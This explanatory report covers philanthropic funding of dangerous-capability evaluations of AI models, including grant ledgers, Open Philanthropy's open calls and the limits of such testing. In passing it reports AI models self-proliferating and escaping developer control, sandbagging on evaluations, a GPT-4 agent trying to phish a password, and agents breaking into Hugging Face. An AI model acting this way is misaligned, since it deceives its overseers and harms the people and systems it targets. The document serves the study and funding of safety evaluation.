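# Philanthropic funding of dangerous-capability evaluations: what donors paid for and what came of it

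## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why would a donor pay for one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network unaided. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and the British and American governments have set up institutes that run them too. Since 2022, private donors have also paid groups outside the developers, known as third-party evaluators, to build and run them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that mostly measures how much work AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) can do alone.

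*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) gave an early full definition. It separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do. The paper focused on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's machines and earns the money to keep copies of itself running. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds two ideas that matter for every evaluation a donor funds. Evaluators measure a model against a threshold, a level of ability beyond which severe harm becomes possible, and they use proxy tasks because letting an amateur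 try to build a real bioweapon would be too dangerous.

### One test from start to finish

One worry is that a chatbot could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky describes this threat in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still want to use it, so a model that could give the same advice would greatly increase the number of people able to try.

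Evaluators then need a part of that threat that they can test safely. Work in biology relies on protocols, step-by-step lab instructions that often fail the first few times, so an adviser who cannot work out why a protocol failed is not much use. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organisation, wrote a set of questions that each give the model a protocol and a description of what went wrong when somebody followed it, and the model has to find the fault. The questions are part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for the benchmark. Luca Righetti, who worked there, describes this example in his 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*.

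Evaluators also need access to the model. Anyone can query a model that is already on sale, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's permission, which comes with conditions. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Evaluators also have to get the model's best performance out of it, which the field calls elicitation. FutureHouse let its human experts use tools but gave the models none, so the models may have looked weaker than they were. The effect can be large. Righetti cites Google's Project Zero, a security research team, whose score on one kind of software-exploit test rose from 2% to 71% when it switched to a newer model with better tools. Because both changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from elicitation, but an evaluator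 who had stopped at 2% would have drawn a badly wrong conclusion.

A benchmark score means little without human scores to compare it with. When FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024, the models it tested did well below the level of a PhD researcher, which suggested they would not be much help to a terrorist. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in lab instructions, against about 79% for experts with internet access. When models score this high, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate them or rule out dangerous capabilities.

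### Ruling a danger out, and ruling it in

The score cannot settle whether o1-preview was dangerous. Righetti's complaint about tests of this kind is that a model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't show whether a model is a threat, because evaluators deliberately set tasks easier than the harm they worry about. Someone who cannot troubleshoot a protocol cannot mentor a novice through building a whole weapon, but many people who can troubleshoot one could not provide that mentoring either.

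To rule a danger in, a test must be so realistic that a high score is strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. Righetti describes a trial in which non-experts each get $50,000 and a garage-style lab and spend three months trying to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift, or how much better people do with its help than with other resources. (A reader of the essay pointed out that if both groups did well, that would be very bad news, but the model would not be the cause.) The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry guide, calls trials like this "threat simulation" and distinguishes them from the cheaper "bottleneck" assessment, which tests a single skill that experts think holds attackers back.

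A cheap evaluation can mislead. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a frontier model made non-experts much better at writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but a separate laboratory trial found no significant effect on finishing the work. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, or how well a test score tracks the real-world ability.

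Ruling out a dangerous capability is also less reliable than it sounds. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies an unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat "it cannot do this" as a statistical hypothesis about a success rate. Simple arithmetic shows how many attempts it can take to test one. If a model would succeed on 1% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at 299 attempts. For a success rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. Few evaluators will run that many when each attempt takes hours of an expert's time. Even then, they would have dealt only with bad luck in sampling,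 not with weak elicitation or a model that underperforms on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research priorities, concedes that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

### Why the money started in 2022 and 2023

One reason to fund these evaluations was that models had begun to gain potentially dangerous abilities. Righetti quotes the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. METR began in 2022 under Beth Barnes as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a dangerous-capability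 test in mid-2023 mostly meant naming an undesirable behaviour and using improvised techniques to try to elicit it from the model.

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced Open Philanthropy's first open call for such work, in November 2023, citing the surprise of GPT-4 and experts' wide disagreement about what would follow. The foundation argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute because most of them scored chatbots on self-contained questions. It wanted tests on which a high score would persuade a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone expecting catastrophe. It hoped these would help policymakers fit safety rules to the actual risk and give everyone advance notice of trouble. It also considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged the benefits larger.

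Donors also had a reason not to leave evaluations entirely to AI companies. A developer has an incentive to play down the risks of its own model, as Open Philanthropy noted in its February 2025 call. An evaluator needs funding from elsewhere to be free of that incentive. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine money from many donors and choose grants on their behalf.

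### From a grant to a changed decision

A grant for an evaluation reduces risk only if the money produces a test, the test gives a credible result, and a decision-maker sees that result and makes a different decision because of it. Any of these steps can fail.

A donor who funds an evaluation assumes that the hazard it tests for is real and that the work lacks money. This looked reasonable in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues found very few evaluations aimed at extreme harms and an underdeveloped supply of outside auditors. It looks weaker where a developer would have run much the same test anyway, because the grant then buys an independent check but little new knowledge.

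The donor also assumes that somebody can build a test hard enough to last. Models came close to the expert score on LAB-Bench's protocol questions in about two months. Building tests still takes skilled people. When METR had models design new evaluations in late 2026, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

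An evaluation's credibility depends on the evaluator's access to the model and ability to elicit its full capabilities, and both require the developer's cooperation. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor. But many of METR's checks against badly underestimating the model relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. For GPT-5, METR had earlier turned such assurances into a written checklist and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders still have to trust the company's answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's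 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that evaluation is getting harder.

The result also has to reach people who can act on it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. A regulator reading the published version can see METR's conclusions but has limited means of checking the reasons for them.

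The last step is the decision, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that decision-makers can misunderstand an accurate result or override it in favour of other priorities. If-then commitments were the proposed remedy. A developer promises in advance that if a model reaches capability X, it will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y is deployment that reliably stops users from extracting that advice, plus security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. Ordinary tests are easier to pass than the harm is to cause, so a commitment can leave a buffer by triggering the safeguards when tests show that the capability is near.

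The idea suits a field in which experts disagree. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same promise, since the sceptic expects to pay only for testing. It also gives test designers something definite to measure. Karnofsky developed it with METR in 2023, while he was still at Open Philanthropy, and he now works on Anthropic's own version of such a policy, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar.

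Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low, that regulation would have to follow, and that early versions might contain escape clauses in case a less careful rival pulled ahead. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2025 call on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was harsher, calling the companies' frameworks "safety-washing" and saying that no decision could follow from the kind of benchmarks the foundation was funding. The reply was that companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not govern these decisions in the long run. That answers the charge of naivety about companies, but it leaves governments to act on the results and gives no reason to expect that they will.

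Suppose that each of the five assumptions (right hazard, durable test, credible result, informed decision-maker, changed decision) has a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others. Even on these invented and generous figures, the chance that all five hold for a donor's grant is about one in three (0.8⁵).

### One named danger, or the whole field

A grant to measure AI-assisted pathogen work is hazard-specific, meaning that it funds work to reduce or measure one named danger. A general-capacity grant instead pays for training, institutions, theory or policy skill that would help with whichever danger turns out to matter. A hazard-specific grant does good if the donor named the right danger and somebody acts on the result, and then it may do a great deal. A general-capacity grant does a little good in many different futures, but slowly and in ways that are hard to trace. A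 researcher trained in 2023 might do her important work in 2030, on a problem that nobody had named when the grant was made.

If the chance that the donor picked the right hazard in the invented example drops from eight in ten to three in ten, and nothing else changes, the chance of success falls to about one in eight. A general-capacity grant of the same size would then be the better choice if its average benefit across all futures exceeded an eighth of what the specific grant achieves when everything goes right. Nobody has good numbers for this comparison, but the two kinds of giving differ most in how much they depend on foresight. Karnofsky lists foresight among the weak points of his own framework, because the risks that get attention today may not be the ones that matter most, and some that matter may not have occurred to anyone yet.

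He also gives the best reply, which is that many different threats call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model). A test aimed at bioweapons can therefore lead a company to take precautions that also help against dangers nobody tested for. The two sorts of grant overlap on the funding side as well. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks on named dangers and said it preferred these to tests of general precursor skills, but it also offered money for the basic science of evaluation and for better outside access to models, both of which would help in testing for almost anything.

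## Who has paid whom since 2022, and how much?

Between 2022 and 2025, private donors disclosed grants worth about $68 million to organisations that run dangerous-capability evaluations as all or part of their work. More than half came in one award in October 2024, and about 70% went to one project, Canary, which METR shares with the think tank RAND. The total excludes the project grants Open Philanthropy made through its open calls and a fair amount of money for which nobody has published a figure.

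### METR and Canary

METR began as Beth Barnes's evaluation team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that otherwise does research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November, both as general support, which a recipient can spend as it thinks best. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, also lists these grants publicly. Its entry for the larger one, *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, gives a two-year term and describes only alignment research. Barnes's team tested GPT-4 and Claude in that period, so some of the money probably paid for that testing, but the amount is unknown. In late 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit and took the name METR.

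METR says its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by the conference nonprofit TED to back a few large projects each year. Members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, from October 2024, reports an award of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, which leaves about $21 million for RAND. The other winners that year included a school-meals charity, the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of Argentine forensic anthropologists. So the largest known gift for dangerous-capability evaluation came from donors who mostly give to other causes, though it isn't clear which members paid for Canary.

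Of the two partners, METR works on what AI agents can do on their own, and RAND works mostly on misuse, such as help with a biological attack. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a goal for 2027 that any new AI system should be able to go through rigorous safety tests before its release, though funding the tests can't force developers to provide their models.

In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million over three years for Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's grant description. The two awards bring RAND's share of the Canary funding to about $31 million, nearly twice METR's, although METR is much better known as an evaluator.

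Other Open Philanthropy money may have reached Canary indirectly. RAND's *Canary* credits both the Audacious Project and RAND's "discretionary research funds". Open Philanthropy has given RAND several gifts for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, including $10.5 million in October 2023 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*) and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Matheny spread both over several programmes, including a technology-policy training scheme, RAND's graduate school and a China research centre. He assigned a separate $6 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Some of this money could have paid for evaluations, but there is no public way to tell, so the $68 million excludes all of it.

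METR's current supporters include the Audacious Project and the pooled funds. METR also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations (Sijbrandij, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, Packard, LaCentra-Sumerlin, Astralis and Expa.org), the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few other people, including Dylan Field and Geoff Ralston. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR gives no amounts for any of these.

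Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not on the list under either name. The list ends with "many others", so METR may still have had a grant from it, but it would be odd to leave out a funder of that size. The two organisations know each other well. Ajeya Cotra, who announced Open Philanthropy's first open call for evaluations, now works at METR. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger names METR as a good place for the kind of strategy research that departing staff had done for him. He adds that Coefficient can support such work in some cases, but doesn't say whether that includes METR. The best-known evaluator therefore grew without visible support from the field's largest donor, at least after it left ARC.

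### Grants to the smaller groups

Open Philanthropy's other grants to evaluators were mostly between one and four million dollars, and some went to very new groups. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a new organisation that planned to research how to evaluate whether AI models are aligned and safe, focusing on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and on detecting deceptive models, with some work on governance. The description does not mention tests of dangerous capabilities. When Open Philanthropy made a follow-on grant in May 2024, it put capability evaluations first among Apollo's areas of work.

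Palisade Research, which studies AI's abilities in hacking, deception and persuasion, received general support in June 2024 (Good Ventures, *Palisade Research — General Support*) and again in spring 2025 (Good Ventures, *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*). Open Philanthropy also funded a new research group under Owain Evans to test whether models have dangerous capabilities. Apart from the Canary gift, this is the only Open Philanthropy grant in the ledger below whose sole stated purpose is such testing.

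SecureBio is harder to classify because it is a biosecurity nonprofit that also builds tests of AI models. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years for work on technologies and policies against catastrophic pandemics. The description doesn't mention AI. Two further grants to SecureBio, of $3.43 million and $570,000, funded early detection of new pathogens, partly by genetic sequencing. They have no obvious connection to testing AI models, so they are not included in the count.

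The other regular donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has an unusual way of choosing grants. Each member of a panel estimates, for every applicant, how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far he wants to defer to each panellist. An algorithm turns these estimates into a proposed split, which he can adjust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) noted that the system tends to favour projects that at least one panellist is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, so a grant is weak evidence of consensus. SecureBio's whole award in 2025 came from one of three panels, while METR's came from all three.

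Much of the money for evaluators in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also has a condition attached. Tallinn had begun to make matching pledges, which pay out only as other people donate. These pledges made up $428,000 of the $548,000 recommended for METR and $928,000 of the $1,133,000 recommended for Palisade. Applicants that accepted the condition got a better score from the algorithm, but evaluators can't budget for money that depends on other people's donations.

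The ledger puts these grants in date order. The figures for late 2023 add up what Tallinn gave through three related channels.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Terms | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $265,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures |
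| Nov 2022 | SecureBio | $1,420,937 | Biosecurity research, three years | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures |
| Jun 2023 | Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs | Open Philanthropy |
| Late 2023 | Apollo Research | $882,500 | General support | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Late 2023 | Palisade Research | $565,627 | General support | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
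| Late 2023 | SecureBio | $548,000 | General support | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| May 2024 | Apollo Research | $2,178,700 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2024 | Palisade Research | $1,680,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures |
| Oct 2024 | METR | about $17 million | Canary | The Audacious Project, per METR |
| Oct 2024 | RAND | about $21 million | Canary | The Audacious Project, per METR |
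| Nov 2024 | SecureBio | $4,000,000 | General support, three years | Open Philanthropy |
| By Feb 2025 | Owain Evans's group | $1,171,120 | New group to test for dangerous capabilities | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | Palisade Research | $1,843,463 | General support | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures |
| 2025 | METR | $548,000 | General support, mostly a matching pledge | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
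| 2025 | Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | General support, mostly a matching pledge | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | SecureBio | $754,000 | General support | Tallinn, via Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Sep 2025 | RAND | $10,000,000 | Canary, three years | Open Philanthropy, per Longterm Wiki |

Donors gave about $49 million of the $68 million explicitly for dangerous-capability evaluation, all of it to Canary and Evans's group. The total rises to about $60 million if one includes everything that went to Apollo, Palisade and METR, because testing models is a large part of what they do. The remaining $8 million went to ARC and SecureBio, which had plenty of other work to pay for.

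### Against what total?

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could only absorb large sums later.

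Evaluation groups have received a small share of this. Excluding SecureBio, the Open Philanthropy grants in the ledger from 2024 and 2025 total about $17 million, including Evans's grant, whose exact date is uncertain. That is about 3% of the $519 million the funder committed over those two years. This may overstate the share, because $10 million of the $17 million is the Canary gift to RAND, which came through the AI governance and policy team, and the yearly totals may not include that team's grants. Without the RAND gift, the share is a little over 1%.

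Including project grants from the open calls would raise both percentages, which measure only support for evaluators as organisations, such as money for staff and rent. According to Coefficient Giving, the technical AI safety team alone increased its grantmaking from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Some of those grants paid for evaluations.

The biggest grants of 2026 went elsewhere, judging by the ones that Coefficient Giving chose to describe. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, and called this its largest AI safety grant ever. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress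 and builds benchmarks. That renewal is about as large as all the grants in the ledger combined. Coefficient Giving did not mention METR, Apollo, Palisade or SecureBio in its description.

A few examples in a blog post are weak evidence, since the funder makes hundreds of grants a year and chose examples of grantees with growing ambitions. It is also unclear which groups count as evaluators. Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure general ability, such as mathematical skill, but people use the results to judge how close dangerous abilities are. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and METR does similar work. Counting Epoch and Redwood as evaluators would make the total several times higher.

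Tallinn's fund is much smaller. It moved about $125 million between 2022 and 2025, according to yearly totals that Longterm Wiki copied from the fund's home page. In the 2025 round, METR, Palisade and SecureBio together got about $2.4 million of the $34.3 million total, or 7%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got about $2 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also sets out how the fund would have allocated a larger budget. With another $5 million, SecureBio would have gained more than any other applicant ($780,000). With another $15 million, METR would have gained the most ($1.21 million). So the panellists thought METR could still make good use of extra money a year after its share of Canary, which is some evidence that donors had not already given evaluators all they could spend.

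Excluding Canary, and the $1.2 million for Evans's group because its award date is uncertain, the grants in the ledger total about $3 million in 2022, $3.5 million in 2023, $8 million in 2024 and $4 million in 2025. These totals show little trend, whereas Coefficient's doubled and then nearly tripled. The ledger has large gaps, so these figures don't establish that donors lost interest.

### Where the ledger is incomplete

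The ledger appears to have only about half of what Palisade received in 2024. Grantable's *Palisade Research*, a page that compiles American tax filings, lists seven grantmakers that together gave Palisade about $1.7 million that year, led by Founders Pledge with $726,000. Good Ventures is not among the seven, so its $1.68 million from that June appears to be separate. Some of the seven, such as the National Philanthropic Trust, pass on money for donors whose names the filings don't give, so a gift from Tallinn, for example, could appear under his fund's name in one record and under an intermediary's in another.

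The problem is worse for METR, because most of its supporters are listed without amounts. The $17 million from Canary is probably a large part of METR's income, but outsiders can't tell how large.

Multi-year awards distort comparisons between years. SecureBio's $4 million grant is 13% of Open Philanthropy's 2024 biosecurity giving if counted entirely in that year, and about 4% if spread evenly over three years. Funders also revise amounts. Open Philanthropy changed its figure for Palisade's first grant two months after the award, and its figure for Evans's group in February 2025.

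The ledger covers only two rounds from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, late 2023 and 2025. It leaves out any evaluators that received grants in 2024, the fund's biggest year, when it gave $41 million. The fund plans to distribute another $20 million to $40 million from its 2026 round, with announcements through the autumn.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, also makes grants. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes Apollo, for software that watches AI agents for signs of scheming; SecureBio, for evaluations of AI agents; FutureHouse, which built LAB-Bench; and Morgan State University, which will compare how people do at cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. These grants are for single projects, so they would not belong in a ledger of support for organisations even if the amounts were given, but they mean that some groups with philanthropic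 backing also take money that comes through the industry.

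## What did the open calls ask for, and what did they buy?

Open Philanthropy ran two open calls for tests of AI capabilities, publishing what it would fund and on what criteria, and letting anyone apply. The ledger of grants to evaluators leaves out the money given through these calls. The first opened in November 2023 and closed the next July after $25 million in grants. The second opened in February 2025 and asked for harder tests of a shorter list of dangers. Public grant pages account for about $19.7 million of the $25 million. The 2023 call covered almost any work that matters in the real world, but roughly three-quarters of the $19.7 million went to tests of hacking, AI research and biology.

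### The 2023 call

Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not settle the argument over AI risk because of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts who feared catastrophe and experts who didn't had made the same forecasts of how models would improve on two well-known benchmarks, MATH (maths problems) and MMLU (exam questions). Both groups expected the same scores, so the scores could not show which group was right about the danger.

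The foundation wanted benchmarks that would help people judge whether AI agents were close to having any of several very large effects. Agents might replace people in professions that employ much of the workforce, or greatly speed up research, especially research on AI itself. They might also steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or spread bioweapons. The call was partly about economic forecasting from the start, since replacing workers is not a dangerous capability.

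Grants were to run from six months to two years and be worth $300,000 to $3 million, including the cost of querying models and renting computers. Companies could apply for funding for a specific project. Applicants had to deliver a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on its environment, which could include people, plus at least one agent's results on them. One example task was to prepare a nice meal for four, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to cook. The agent would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human sous-chef.

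Open Philanthropy's call excluded much of what people now call AI safety testing. It would not pay for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how well agents work when they don't refuse. It also excluded tests of a model's values and benchmarks that only score a chatbot's written answers. Studies of AI's wider effects, such as surveys and workplace trials, went to a sister call, which Coefficient Giving records as closing in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. Proposals for better agents were also ineligible, which became important when critics looked at who had received the money.

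Open Philanthropy judged eligible proposals on three criteria. The most important was construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Its example was a psychologist who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone unhappy might give a high answer because it sounds better, and an AI benchmark can mislead in the same way. The foundation therefore preferred tasks from real professions and was wary of games, since there is no agreement on what skill at chess implies about skill at work. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for its webinar for applicants, gave WebShop, a simulated online shop, as a good example. The WebShop benchmark also measures how well an agent's skill in the simulation carries over to real websites.

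Open Philanthropy also wanted the hardest tasks to be consequential, meaning that almost anyone would be impressed, or alarmed, if an agent could do them. The extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. In practice the bar was much lower. A task had to take an ordinary expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. That was demanding for about two years, from 2023 until late 2025, when METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

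The remaining criterion was a continuous scale, so that scores would rise gradually and give some warning. A 2023 test by Megan Kinniment and colleagues illustrates the idea. Their agent, built on GPT-4, tried to trick a volunteer into giving away a password. It researched the target online and wrote a decent email, but its fake web page looked unconvincing. A pass-or-fail score would have missed most of that progress. Kinniment and colleagues allowed for partial completion, and Open Philanthropy suggested going further, for instance by counting how often a person has to help. It admitted that it didn't know how to guarantee smooth progress, because scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%.

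To get these qualities, it would give up others that researchers usually value, including low cost, objective marking and exact reproducibility. It would even accept a benchmark of ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, a well-known test of web browsing, has 812. Scores on so few tasks are much less precise. A model that succeeds at half of all such tasks could score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a sample of twenty by luck alone.

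### Where the $25 million went

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish a short page for each grant, and most of these pages identify the open call that the grant came through. The table sorts the grants by the danger each test is most relevant to. This sorting is a judgement, because most of the descriptions include the skill being tested but not the harm.

| Subject | Recipient and lead | What the grant was to test | Amount | Record |
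|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stanford (Percy Liang) | Cybersecurity skills of agents | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking | New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking | University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | Cybersecurity skills | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking | University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking tasks | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
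| Hacking | Straumli (Paul Bricman) | Cyber-offence | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking | ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | Attacks that beat published defences | $130,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Open Philanthropy |
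| AI research | Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Biology research and development | $2,946,250 | Open Philanthropy |
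| Science in general | Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Professional work | Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Professional work | UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | Software engineering | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
| Professional work | Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | Web-based office tasks | $547,452 | Good Ventures |
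| Professional work | Cambridge (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Other | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Other | Harmony Intelligence | Making money unaided | $54,270 | Good Ventures |

Six grants for hacking received $8.07 million, or 41% of the total in the table. AI research got $3.95 million (20%), biology $2.95 million (15%), ordinary professional work $2.85 million (14%) and science in general $1.7 million (9%). The two remaining grants make up about 1%.

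About $5.3 million of the $25 million is missing from the table. Two rows are also a little uncertain. Open Philanthropy describes Hashimoto's grant without mentioning the call, and leaving it out would lower the total to $18.8 million. Kenney's grant has the same purpose as the one to the Algorithmic Research Group, which followed support from September 2023, according to its page. If Kenney's grant was that earlier support, Open Philanthropy made it two months before publishing the call and later credited it to the call.

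The only biology grant is the largest of all, at just under the $3 million limit. Its description refers to biology research in general and doesn't mention weapons. The description of the $1.7 million grant to the Center for Open Science, which works on making research more reliable, is also general and doesn't mention weapons. According to Wu (2024), in *Benchmark*, the centre is working with three universities on that project, partly to test whether models can tell if a published claim is true. The results would matter equally to journal editors and to people worried about AI-run laboratories.

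The emptiest category is escape from human oversight, one of the dangers that worried Open Philanthropy most. The closest grant in the table is $54,270 for a benchmark of agents making money on their own, which a model would need to do to support itself outside its developer's control. The category is so empty partly because the call excluded tests of a model's values, and partly because METR, the group most experienced in this area, had a conflict of interest. In September 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, Cotra wrote that it would not be eligible because she was married to Paul Christiano, who ran the centre. The published call disclosed the marriage and recommended METR's task suite to applicants as an example to follow. The conflict may partly explain why METR, after leaving the centre, has no visible grant from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor.

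The field is small, and there are other connections between the funder and its grantees. Liang, Hashimoto and Tramèr all commented on a draft of the call and later received money for benchmarks. Their three grants total $3.9 million, a fifth of the amount in the table. Open Philanthropy disclosed their help by thanking them by name, and a funder that wants good criteria has to ask people who know how to build benchmarks. But commenting on the draft also gave the three an early look at the criteria.

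### LAB-Bench and Cybench

Two products of the call became well known, partly because the British and American governments' AI institutes used both in testing models before release.

LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's benchmark, groups its questions by the kind of work a biologist does, such as reading tables and figures, planning experiments, or working with the faulty lab protocols described earlier. FutureHouse gave the models no tools when it first tested them, so one of the best-known results of a call for agent benchmarks was at first a test of chatbots answering questions, the kind of benchmark Open Philanthropy had complained about.

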